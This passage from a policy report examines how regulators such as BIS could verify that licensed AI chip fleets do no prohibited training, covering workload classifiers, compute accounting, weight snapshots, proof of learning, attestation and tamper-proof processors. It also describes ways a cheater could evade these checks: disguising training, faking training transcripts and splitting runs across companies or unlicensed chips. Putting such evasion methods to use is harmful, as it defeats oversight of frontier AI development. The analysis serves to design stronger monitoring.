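Rahman and Tajdari tested this over five rounds, alternately inventing new disguises and retraining the classifier. After training on examples of a disguise, the classifier caught it every time. When they withheld one of the 20 kinds of disguise from the training data, the classifier caught that kind 92.2 percent of the time on average. The hardest disguises to catch were designed with full knowledge of how an earlier version of the classifier worked, and the classifier caught only 43 to 87 percent of them when it hadn't been trained on them. BIS would therefore have a reason to keep its classifier secret, but secrecy would make it harder for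 an honest licensee to contest a result.

For three of four disguises, Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier caught at least 99 percent of recordings, even when it had not seen the disguise before. It caught 48 to 88 percent for the fourth, but a second test designed for that weakness raised the rate to at least 98 percent.

The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. If the same losses applied to a run that would normally take 146 days on 20,000 H100s, it would take about 200 to 475 days. The strongest disguise against the data center meter went undetected in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the program still caught at least 87 percent of the runs that used it. In small experiments, this disguise required roughly two to four times as much computation to reach the same result. A company competing with other developers would probably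 find such delays unacceptable, but a government that badly wanted the model might accept them.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy will become more important as disguises improve, because training on a token takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it. This is true, but an inspector can't apply the ratio without knowing how many tokens the chip processed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, also measured Nvidia A100 chips and found that power draw alone puts only a weak limit on how much computation could have taken place. The energy needed for one operation depends on factors such as the number format and the data.

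Whether the measurements can be trusted also depends on who is cheating. If a tenant disguises its work, an honest operator can still read the chip's counters reliably. But an operator that is itself breaking the license could report false readings, unless the chips sign their measurements or the inspector uses separate sensors. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) proposes timing and memory tests that don't rely on the chip's firmware or built-in counters, but these mainly show how heavily the chip is being used.

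### Checking chips against their declared work

A monitor can learn what the permitted work looks like and flag everything else, instead of learning what training looks like. The 1990s supercomputer safeguards similarly required a statistical profile of each approved program.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a monitor that measures supply current on one H200 running a very small language model. The monitor learned only from recordings of the chip sitting idle and running inference (processing prompts and generating answers). It still flagged at least 99.9 percent of recordings of disguised training. It also detected all 188 short periods of training inserted into inference, typically within three seconds.

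The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 monitored chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The true rate could be higher or lower, because the chip was active for only about half an hour of the test.

This method suits a licensee that runs a few fixed models, such as a hospital group with one medical assistant. It would be harder to use at a cloud company, where tenants constantly introduce new programs and inspectors would have to record each one. Inspectors would also have to repeat the recordings on different days, because when Kimpson used recordings from a single day, the monitor flagged 29 percent of the same permitted work on other days.

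Inspectors have to supervise the recordings closely, because errors in them can make the monitor miss training without causing any false alarms. Kimpson therefore recommends testing the monitor regularly with known training jobs. Even then, an alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which might have been training, a physics simulation or a software update.

### From a flag to a violation

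Most customers of a data center will be honest, so even an accurate classifier will produce mainly false alarms. Suppose a data center runs 10,000 jobs and 10 of them are prohibited. A classifier that catches 95 percent of the prohibited jobs will flag 9 or 10 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 9,990 jobs, it will raise about 100 false alarms, and only about one flag in 12 will be correct.

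| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited jobs | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Permitted jobs | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
| All jobs | 109.4 | 9,890.6 | 10,000 |

The classifier is still useful, because inspectors look into about 110 jobs instead of 10,000. But it would be unfair to shut down a customer over a flag alone. The operator should first ask what the job was and compare the answer with its records. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation but does not by itself mean that a country has broken its obligations.

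Watching a job for longer removes some of the false alarms. Recording a chip in half-minute segments gives 2,880 recordings a day, and at Rahman and Tajdari's error rate about 88 of them would be mistaken for training. An inspector could question a customer only if most of its recordings looked like training.

However, this doesn't help if the classifier consistently mistakes one kind of permitted work for training. Kimpson tried two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. The one trained to recognize disguises labeled every recording of the model reading prompts as training. The other made this mistake in only 2.4 percent of recordings but completely missed one of the disguised training runs. Differences between the two experiments may explain part of this result. But some large services use separate chips just for reading prompts, and a classifier that mistakes this work for training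 would flag those chips constantly.

Most licenses would probably permit some training. The specimen clause from earlier, for example, allows a hospital group to fine-tune a model, so correctly detecting that fine-tuning with a classifier would not show a violation. The inspector also needs to know the size of the job.

It is therefore better to look at chip-hours first. The specimen clause requires a statement from any customer that uses more than 7 million H100-hours in a year. A data center with 20,000 H100s can sell about 175 million H100-hours a year, so no more than 25 customers can exceed the threshold. An inspector can examine that many individually, using the classifier to check any customer's claim that it does only inference. A customer could still stay under the threshold by dividing a job among several accounts, so the operator also has to check who owns each account.

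### Reinforcement learning and other mixed work

The studies mostly sort work into training, inference and everything else. These categories are too coarse for rules that depend on what a model is for, such as the exemption for recommender systems.

Reinforcement learning is a more serious problem because much of it is inference. In the previous chapter's example, a perfect classifier would correctly label the 128,000 H100s generating attempts as only running a model.

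If the same chips alternate between generating attempts and updating the weights, a monitor like Kimpson's would probably notice the updates. But the inspector would still have to decide how much of the inference belonged to the training run. If the developer trained on only the best tenth of the attempts, inference would make up 77 percent of the run's compute. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, an inspector who counted only what the classifier labels as training would count 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the limit in the specimen clause.

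It isn't clear how well existing classifiers would handle such a run. Rahman and Tajdari list no reinforcement learning among their workloads, and all of Gargiulo and Kulp's training examples were fine-tuning. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply, since small reinforcement learning runs fit on the kind of hardware these studies already used.

Better classifiers still wouldn't show where the generated text goes, but business records might. A company that uses 128,000 chips to serve the public should have many users and enough revenue to pay for the chips. If it has neither, the operator has good reason to ask who is receiving the text.

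## How could a licensee prove that its whole fleet did no prohibited training?

A licensee can show how it trained one model by giving an inspector the training data, the code and copies of the weights from several stages of the run. But the inspector can't tell from these what the licensee did with its other chips. To prove that it trained no prohibited model, the licensee has to account for how it used nearly all of its chips nearly all of the time.

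A licensee that gives inspectors generous access could probably show that a frontier run on its declared chips is unlikely. It can prove much less about chips it has not declared or chips that belong to other companies. The proof has four parts:

- The inspector knows where every licensed chip is.
- The licensee has declared what those chips did in every hour.
- The declarations are true.
- The licensee has no undeclared chips that it could use for a prohibited run.

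Baker and colleagues divide the problem similarly for international agreements. They point out that a cheater has to defeat only one part of the proof and will choose the part where it is least likely to be caught. For example, accurate meters on every declared rack are of little use if the licensee has a second data center that nobody has visited.

The first part is the easiest, because inspectors can check the chips' serial numbers on site. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave.

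### Accounting for every chip-hour

In compute accounting, the licensee shows that enough of its chip-hours went to permitted work that no prohibited run could fit in the rest. Suppose it has 100,000 H100s, and the license bans training above 10^26 FLOP. At 40 percent of peak speed, the fleet can perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, so the smallest prohibited run would take about a third of its capacity. The inspector therefore has to confirm that more than two thirds of the capacity went to other work.

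Those 90 days contain 216 million H100-hours, and a prohibited run would need about 70 million of them. The licensee might present the following accounts:

| Use | Million H100-hours | How the inspector confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Inference in pods with capped connections | 100 | Checks the cables and the cap |
| Switched off or idle | 16 | Reads the power meters |
| Training of permitted models | 40 | Repeats samples of the training |
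| Unconfirmed | 60 | |

If the chips are assumed to run at 40 percent of peak speed, the unconfirmed hours are enough for only 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP and the licensee passes, but at 50 percent they are enough for 1.07 × 10^26 FLOP and it fails. An inspector should assume a cheater writes efficient code, and the license should specify the efficiency to use in the calculation.

The inspector also can't fully confirm the 40 million hours of declared training. By examining the model and its training data, the inspector can work out how many operations the training required, but not how long the chips took to perform them. If the training required 2 × 10^25 FLOP, an efficient developer would have needed only about 14 million H100-hours. The other 26 million might have gone to slow code or hidden training. If the inspector counts them as unconfirmed, the unconfirmed total rises to 86 million hours and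 the licensee fails.

This could be unfair to an honest company whose programs run less efficiently than inspectors assume. Baker and colleagues note that programs use anywhere from below 1 percent to around 90 percent of a chip's peak speed. They suggest giving companies technical help to reach the assumed efficiency. Inspectors could also estimate the number of operations from power use, or check whether a chip's power draw matches the declared work, within the limits described in the previous chapter.

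A dishonest licensee could also exaggerate its permitted work. It could declare the same job twice, add useless calculations to the code it shows the inspector without running them, or declare inference whose answers it can predict without running the full model. Inspectors can search for duplicate jobs fairly easily, but Baker and colleagues expect useless calculations to be harder to find.

Some customers use AI chips for work other than AI, such as simulating the weather. An inspector could ask them to use ordinary processors instead or, if the work isn't sensitive, to show their code. A large amount of such work would be suspicious, for example if an AI company claimed to have spent a billion dollars on weather simulations.

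The larger the fleet and the lower the threshold, the more of its capacity the licensee has to account for. The length of the accounting period also matters:

| Fleet | Training limit | Share to confirm over 90 days | Share to confirm over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 H100s | 10^26 FLOP | None | 60% |
| 100,000 H100s | 10^26 FLOP | 67% | 92% |
| 500,000 H100s | 10^26 FLOP | 93% | 98% |
| 100,000 H100s | 10^25 FLOP | 97% | 99% |

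The last column is the safer guide. A licensee with 100,000 chips could cheat by setting aside about 8,000 of them for a year to complete a 10^26 FLOP run. Those chips would make up only 8 percent of the fleet's capacity in each 90-day period, so the licensee would easily pass. The accounting period should therefore be at least as long as the longest run a developer might plausibly attempt.

If ruling out a prohibited run requires accounting for 98 or 99 percent of a fleet's compute, small measurement errors could hide a whole run. Compute accounting therefore works best for a fleet that is not much larger than a prohibited run would need.

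Baker and colleagues point out that if a license bans only training, inspectors don't have to check what each inference job did. They can establish how much of the fleet did something other than training and examine the rest closely. This works only if the license doesn't cover inference that contributes to training, such as generating attempts for reinforcement learning.

### Random snapshots

Inspectors can check random moments instead of accounting for every hour. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit proposed that a chip's firmware briefly freeze the chip at unpredictable times and copy the model weights in its memory to the operator's storage. The chip would also record a hash of the copy, a short code that would almost certainly be different if anyone changed the copy. If the times were predictable, the operator could load a harmless model just before each copy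 was made.

Later, inspectors choose chips at random and read the hashes. For each hash, the operator must produce the matching weights and a training transcript, which contains the training data, the settings and copies of the weights from different stages. In a large run, each chip holds only a small part of the model, but that part still depends on the run's whole history. A snapshot that matches no declared run is evidence of a violation.

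The number of snapshots to check depends on how much of the fleet's work the prohibited run makes up. If a fraction f of all snapshots come from that run, and inspectors check n snapshots at random, the chance of finding at least one from the run is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 0.1 percent of the snapshots belong to a prohibited run, about 3,000 checks give a 95 percent chance of catching it. A 10^26 FLOP run would take up roughly that share of a year's work by eight million H100s. Catching a run at a single licensee with 100,000 H100s takes far fewer checks. It takes 8 if the run uses a third of the fleet for 90 days, and 36 if it uses 8 percent of the fleet for a year.

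Shavit made a more detailed estimate, assuming that each chip takes a snapshot about every ten days. If training runs were limited to about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, inspectors would have to examine about 60 of an owner's 100,000 H100s a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching a run twice that size within a month of its end. If the limit were about 10^25 FLOP, they would have to examine about 770.

He assumed a run of twice the limit because snapshots taken before the run passes the limit don't prove a violation. The developer could still have stopped in time. A license can make earlier snapshots useful by requiring customers to declare large jobs in advance, as the specimen clause does. A snapshot of undeclared training would then show that the customer's statement was false, perhaps early enough to stop the run.

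An operator with unlimited access to its own chips can probably defeat the firmware on some of them, so inspectors would examine chips in person as well as reading the chips' reports remotely. They would check the serial number and stored hashes and look for physical damage, since most attacks on the hardware leave marks. A cheater would have to hide the changes on all of the thousands of chips it uses, because inspectors need to find only one altered chip.

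However, the scheme requires firmware that can find the weights in a chip's memory, even though different programs store them in different places. BIS could require such firmware as a condition of new exports, but many chips already in use may lack the necessary security features. Shavit also found no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a model or doing other work, such as modeling the climate. He concluded that some chips would have to be exempt until researchers solve this problem. The licensee would have to account for those chips in some other way.

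### Re-running declared work

A licensee could invent a transcript of a permitted run that never took place, to account for chips that were training a prohibited model. To detect this, inspectors can repeat parts of the declared work and compare the results. For training, this method is called proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021. The developer saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. An inspector picks a random checkpoint, trains the model from there to the next one with the declared data and code, and checks whether the resulting weights approximately match the saved ones.

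Suppose a developer declares a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP with 1,000 checkpoints. Repeating ten of the intervals between checkpoints takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 26 days on 1,000 H100s. An inspector who does this has a 95 percent chance of finding a false interval only if at least 26 percent are false. If 5 percent are false, the inspector has to repeat 59 intervals for the same chance.

The licensee may not want to send its model to a foreign government's computers, and the inspectors can't rely on the licensee's own machines. Baker and colleagues therefore propose trusted clusters. The inspectors would provide and run the chips, while the licensee's staff would guard the building and control what information leaves it. Ideally, the inspectors would learn little more than whether the licensee had complied.

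Trusting the hardware should be easier under an export license than under an agreement between rivals, because BIS has little reason to suspect that an American chip company secretly designed its chips to deceive the agency. But the licensee has good reason to worry that the inspectors might steal its model.

Even an honest developer may be unable to reproduce its training results exactly, because chips round numbers and the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips often add numbers in whatever order is fastest at that moment, so the results of two identical training runs can gradually diverge.

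Baker and colleagues identify six causes of such differences in inference, including random choices by the software, the way it groups users' requests, and rounding. They think developers can eliminate all six, for instance by recording the random choices and using whole-number arithmetic. Training is harder to reproduce exactly. In some experiments, the random differences were small compared with the signs of cheating, so an inspector could allow for them. But a wider tolerance gives a cheater more room to alter the results.

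Baker and colleagues also describe several ways to fake a transcript:

- **Joining separate runs.** A developer presents parts of two real runs as one. Only the interval where they meet is false, so an inspector who repeats 10 of 1,000 intervals has a 1 percent chance of choosing it. A cheap test of every interval for sudden jumps in the weights would be more effective.
- **Choosing the data.** A developer looks for artificial data, or an order of real data, that leads to the weights it wants to explain. Inspectors can make this harder by requiring random starting weights and a random order of data. They can also check whether the model remembers the text that it supposedly saw most recently.
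- **Hiding instructions in the code.** The supposed training program copies finished weights out of the data file instead of calculating them. An inspector who runs the program gets the right answer, so someone also has to examine the code.

Choi and colleagues tested some of these defenses in 2023, but Baker and colleagues consider the experiments limited and warn that someone may invent new attacks. Requiring training data to be in random order also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its data as it trains.

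Inspectors can check inference by rerunning the model on the same prompts. This requires the operator to store users' prompts, although some AI companies promise customers not to keep any. Baker and colleagues calculate that storage would add only about 0.01 percent to the cost of processing the data, so the main objection is privacy. An operator could reduce the privacy risk by keeping only a random sample for a few days, or by letting large customers store their own records.

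### Six layers of checks

No single method covers all four parts of the proof well, so Baker and colleagues propose six layers. Each layer is a group of similar methods that could in principle show compliance on its own, and a government could use several layers in case one fails.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness | Main cost or difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record and sign traces of their work | A determined cheater could probably defeat it now | May require replacing insecure chips |
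| Network taps | Devices copy samples of the data passing between chips | Nobody has a complete method for matching the data to declared code | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure chip use; a trusted cluster repeats declared work | Works with existing chips, but several technical problems remain | Perhaps one sensor for every chip, plus the trusted clusters |
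| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations, with protection and rewards | Could start with little preparation | Relatively cheap; depends on how loyal staff are to a cheating employer |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Could start with little preparation | Relatively cheap; staff may lie convincingly |
| Intelligence agencies | Spies and intercepted messages reveal hidden work | Agencies already do similar work | May cause conflict; outsiders can't easily check the findings |

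Baker and colleagues mostly describe the costs in words, but a few figures show the scale. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A network tap that copied 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only samples. The researchers' assessments draw on published research, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis. They are informed judgments about methods that, in many cases, nobody had yet built or tested under attack.

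The layers that rely on staff are useful because a large training project needs many people. Published contributor lists include 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Baker and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers by regularly sending many employees to an office that inspectors control, so that an employer can't tell who reported something. But a cheater could limit the project to a few loyal people, especially if AI systems take over more of the engineering.

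Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reach similar conclusions about the technology. They call a data center that both sides trust "a tall order." They are more optimistic about capped connections and secure add-on devices for existing chips. They think researchers could design and test one kind of device in less than two years.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller version of this idea, in which a group of chips could certify that nobody had used them to train a model above a set limit. Scher and Thiergart expect most of the methods they studied to need years of research before they can be used.

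Their most practical advice for a license is that giving inspectors better access can often make up for missing technology. If no device can prove what a rack is doing, an inspector may be able to visit it, examine the cables and ask to see the code. For now, a license could combine chip counts, power meters, capped connections and billing records with a right to question staff. Inspectors would then have to check less of the fleet by re-running its work.

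### Undeclared chips and split runs

The fourth part of the proof, showing that the licensee has no other chips, is the hardest. Inspectors can look for hidden data centers in satellite images or ask companies that supply cooling and electrical equipment. But a cheater could put its chips underground or in another kind of building, or split them among many small sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of mainly searching for data centers, since only a few companies make the most advanced chips.

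BIS can do this for chips that American companies sell from now on. It has much less information about smuggled chips, chips sold before it began tracking them, and chips made in China. A license could require the recipient to declare every AI chip its corporate group owns or rents, wherever it came from. An undeclared cluster would then violate the license regardless of what it was used for, but BIS would still have to find it, most likely through intelligence work or a whistleblower.

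A prohibited training run split among several licensees can go undetected even when inspectors know about every chip. Suppose seven companies each have 100,000 H100s and each accounts for 95 percent of its capacity over 90 days. Each would need to account for only 67 percent to rule out a prohibited run of its own. But the remaining 5 percent is enough for 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP at each company, or almost 1.1 × 10^26 in total, so together they could have trained a prohibited model.

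BIS would have to treat the seven as one fleet and require their combined unaccounted capacity to stay below the limit. Shavit recommends the same approach for snapshots. Combining the fleets requires more inspections, because a prohibited run would make up a smaller share of the total. For the limit of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, the number of chips to examine rises from about 60 a year for one owner with 100,000 H100s to about 6,000 a year for a worldwide fleet of ten million.

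Shavit also estimated the work needed for a limit of 10^25 FLOP and ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector could examine 1,000 a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. A group of governments could afford that, but every country with a large number of chips would have to let the inspectors in, and a US license binds only the companies that accept it.

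Training that combines licensed and unlicensed chips is even harder to detect. Suppose a developer performs 8 × 10^25 FLOP on 20,000 unlicensed chips as fast as H100s, which takes about 117 days. To reach a limit of 10^26 FLOP, it needs only another 2 × 10^25 from the licensee, or 6.5 percent of the capacity of 100,000 H100s over 90 days. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, such as checking each part of the proof against half the real limit. The licensee would then have to account for 84 percent of its capacity over 90 days instead of 67 percent. The developer's use of the licensed chips could still go undetected, because 2 × 10^25 FLOP is below even the halved limit, and no margin helps if the unlicensed chips can do the whole run.

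Snapshots can help reveal a training run that begins on unlicensed chips and continues on licensed ones. The licensed chips then start from a partly trained model, and the developer has to explain where that model came from. If the developer can't produce a transcript that goes back to random starting weights or to a published model, the inspector has a reason to investigate.

If the developer begins the training run on the licensed chips, their records show a permitted run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Every chip-hour is accounted for, the transcript is accurate, and re-running it gives the right results. The developer then copies the weights to the unlicensed chips and continues training there, where the inspector has no snapshots to check.

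## Can attestation confirm compliance without exposing customers' data?

Attestation can already confirm that a licensee's chips are genuine and run approved firmware, without revealing any customer's prompts or code. It can't yet confirm that nobody used the chips to train a prohibited model, because no chip on sale appears to sign a record of how much computation it has done or what kind. Researchers have proposed several ways to check this, but most are still designs or small experiments.

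### One report from chip to regulator

Suppose a data center in Malaysia has Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200, and BIS wants a daily report from each chip.

NVIDIA fuses a secret signing key into each chip during manufacturing, and no software, firmware or host computer can read it. The verifier uses the chip's signature and NVIDIA's certificate to confirm that the chip is genuine and identify which chip it is.

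When the chip starts up, it performs a measured boot. It hashes each piece of firmware before running it, so altered firmware produces a different hash. According to NVIDIA, the H100 uses this process to produce a signed set of measurements called an attestation report. The verifier learns from the report which firmware the chip runs and whether confidential computing is on, but nothing about the customer's work.

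To check a training restriction, the report would need a third part, such as a count of the operations the chip has performed. The count would have to come from a monotonic counter, which can only go up, so that an operator could not reset it after a prohibited run. The third part could instead be a workload certificate, a signed description of the job, but today's reports contain neither a certificate nor an operation count.

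The chip then signs the whole report together with a random number that the verifier has just sent. Without the random number, an operator could save a good report and send it again later.

Finally, the report goes to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which compares the measurements with reference values for that firmware and returns a pass or a fail. BIS would need only this result. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the individual checks behind it, such as whether a certificate is good, revoked or unknown.

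| Step | What the verifier learns | What stays hidden | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key and certificate | The chip is genuine, and which chip it is | Everything it computes | Yes |
| Measured boot | Firmware and security settings | The customer's programs and data | Yes |
| Counter or workload certificate | Operations performed, perhaps the kind of work | Model, training data and prompts | No |
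| Signature with a fresh random number | The report is new and unaltered | Same as above | Yes |
| Check against reference values | Pass or fail | The measurements, if BIS sees only the result | Yes |

Nvidia is hard to leave out of this process. Even Intel's own verification service forwards the evidence from Nvidia chips to Nvidia and relies on the answer. BIS would therefore depend on a company that earns more when its customers pass. This conflict of interest matters little for checks on firmware, which Nvidia has its own reasons to protect. But if a count of operations could end a large customer's purchases, BIS would probably want to check the signatures itself.

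### Nvidia's location software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software for monitoring data centers and stressed that its chips had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. It made the software generally available in May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence (NVIDIA, 2026). The operator installs a small program on each server that sends readings on power, temperature, utilization and errors to Nvidia's cloud service. The program can't change the chips' settings, and Nvidia publishes the source code so that customers can see what it collects.

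The software can also estimate where a chip is. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, it measures communication delays between the chip and servers that Nvidia runs. Tom's Hardware describes the estimate as about as precise as ordinary internet geolocation.

The method relies on the speed of signals in optical fiber, about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip takes 4 milliseconds or less, the chip can be at most 400 kilometers away, which is consistent with a data center in southern Malaysia. For a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but can't make it seem closer without having copied the key to another device.

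Nvidia first required some customers to use the software in late 2026. In November, cloud providers in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enroll before they could become official Nvidia partners. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* adds that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every user. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for all "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The software is supposed to let these companies verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits.

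Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 chips at that point, while three Chinese companies alone had ordered about 1.3 million H20s. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or penalize companies that ignore it. The announcement also doesn't mention foreign companies that buy chips for their own use.

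### What a training restriction needs

Fleet Intelligence collects some readings that an inspector would want, such as utilization and power, but apparently not in a form the inspector can trust. NVIDIA describes digital signatures only for the integrity measurements, which cover firmware and configuration. The other readings come from software on the operator's own servers, so an operator that was breaking the license could change the software to report that its chips were idle. An honest operator could still use the readings to watch its tenants.

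The software also attests only Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. It can monitor an H100 or H200 but does not verify the chip's integrity, even though the H100 can sign an attestation report.

| What BIS needs to know | What chips on sale can attest | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which chips the licensee has | Identity of each enrolled chip | Chips that the licensee never enrolled |
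| Where the chips are | An estimate from network delays, on some chips | Better precision and coverage of older chips |
| How much computation they did | Nothing | A signed counter |
| Whether they trained a model | At most, which program started | A signed record of the work |
| Which chips worked together | Identity and firmware of some switches and network cards | A signed record of the connections |

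The last row is important because a frontier training run needs thousands of connected chips. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers several of the company's network cards and a switch, which can prove that they are genuine and run the expected firmware. This proof doesn't show which chips exchanged data through them. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the connections between chips, so that two chips can communicate only after each has identified the other. The chips could then report the size of their cluster, or refuse to join one above a set size.

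### Approving a program without seeing the data

Confidential computing is one useful option that a license could adopt now. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that Nvidia's version works only with a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD CPU. The virtual machine behaves like a separate computer within the server, and its signed report combines measurements from the CPU and the Nvidia GPU.

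Normally customers use this report to check the operator, but BIS could use it to check the customer. Suppose a hospital group rents 500 chips to run a medical assistant. BIS publishes the hash of an approved program that can answer questions but contains no training code. Every time the hospital starts the program, the matching hash in the signed report shows BIS that it is the approved one. Neither BIS nor the operator sees a patient's record.

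Attesting that a chip ran an approved program is a modern version of the 1990s rule that supercomputer staff had to certify and lock each program before it could run at full power. It has similar limits. The program must refuse to load other code later, which excludes most general-purpose AI software. Attestation also can't show where the program's output goes, so a customer could use an approved program to generate training data. And the chip may have run other programs at other times, so an inspector still needs compute accounting.

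Confidential computing slows H100s slightly. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek, Copik and colleagues found that it slowed text generation by 4 to 8 percent, and by less for larger batches and longer inputs.

Attestation is harder to use for large training runs because Nvidia supports confidential computing across at most eight chips at a time on its Blackwell servers. A training run on 20,000 chips would involve 2,500 such groups, and their separate reports would not show that they were working on the same model. For now, the method suits customers who want to prove that they only run models. Those who train permitted models have to satisfy the inspector in some other way.

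### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location check. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make chipmakers track where advanced AI chips are and notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, according to *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026).

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing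 in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Two weeks later, Nvidia decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which makes Foster's account more plausible.

By November the Senate had included the bill in its version of the annual defense act, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026). In early December the last committee chairman whose consent the bill needed agreed to include it in the final version. The bill had changed little in the negotiations, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not yet passed the defense act, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

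The bill is less demanding than its supporters' descriptions suggest. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the text that a House committee approved in March. The bill would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law. The mechanism could be software or hardware that reports a chip's location, but it could also be a periodic audit of the building that houses the chip. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the operator could move incriminating equipment elsewhere before a periodic visit. This criticism is fair, although the Commerce Department could choose unannounced inspections or location checks instead.

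The bill would not regulate training. A chip in the approved building would pass every check even if its owner were using it to train a prohibited model. But the bill could force operators to enroll nearly all exported chips in a system that identifies them, which a training restriction would also require.

### Workload certificates

Baker and colleagues propose that chips sign a record of each job. The chip would start up with approved system software that can see its programs and memory. When a job runs, this software would record the number of operations and hashes of the program, the starting weights and the finished weights. The weights themselves would stay private.

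Certificates can show how a model developed because the hash at the end of one stage should match the hash at the start of the next. Suppose the developer trains the 800-billion-parameter model from earlier in 12 equal stages. The model needs 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so each certificate shows 10^25 FLOP. BIS can link the certificates and add up the operations without seeing the model. The total reaches the specimen clause's limit of 10^26 FLOP after the tenth stage, so the eleventh certificate would reveal a violation.

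A developer could try to break this chain by changing a few weights on another computer between stages, so that the hashes no longer match. But the specimen clause treats a starting model whose total is unknown as exceeding the limit, so the developer would have to produce the earlier certificates or start from random weights that BIS could recreate. Like the snapshots in the previous chapter, certificates help against runs that start on unlicensed chips but not against runs that finish there.

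The main technical problem is making the record truthful. As with snapshots, the system software has to find the weights in memory, and it also has to recognize what the program is doing with them, even if the programmer has tried to disguise it. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem. In a large run, the software would also have to combine partial records from thousands of chips.

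### A tamper-protected processor beside the chip

Petrie and colleagues propose moving this work to a second, simpler processor. Under their proposal, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a sealed enclosure would contain the AI chip, its memory and a "guarantee processor" through which all data entering or leaving the chip must pass. The guarantee processor could read the instructions and some of the AI chip's internal state, encrypt outgoing data, and sign claims about the chip's work. Its design would be public so that the licensee, BIS and the importing government could examine it.

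The processors could add up their counts among themselves and report to BIS only whether the total had passed 10^26 operations. In the example above, each of the 20,000 processors would count about 6 × 10^21 operations over the whole run. BIS would not learn the exact size of the run, the design of the model or how efficiently the developer had trained it. The same processors could also limit the size of a cluster, confirm a chip's approximate location, or encrypt finished weights so that only approved chips could run them.

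The enclosure has to resist tampering because the licensee can keep the device in its own building for years. If a sensor detected an attempt to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets, including the signing key. It could then no longer sign attestations, and BIS would notice that the chip had stopped reporting. In a stricter version, the enclosure would also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses inside it.

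Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of this is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. They intend the devices only for chips used in frontier AI.

### A neutral cluster that releases only a verdict

Another option leaves the licensee's chips unchanged and relies on the trusted clusters from the previous chapter, which repeat samples of the declared work. The licensee would encrypt each sample so that only the cluster could read it. The cluster would report only whether the result matched and then erase everything.

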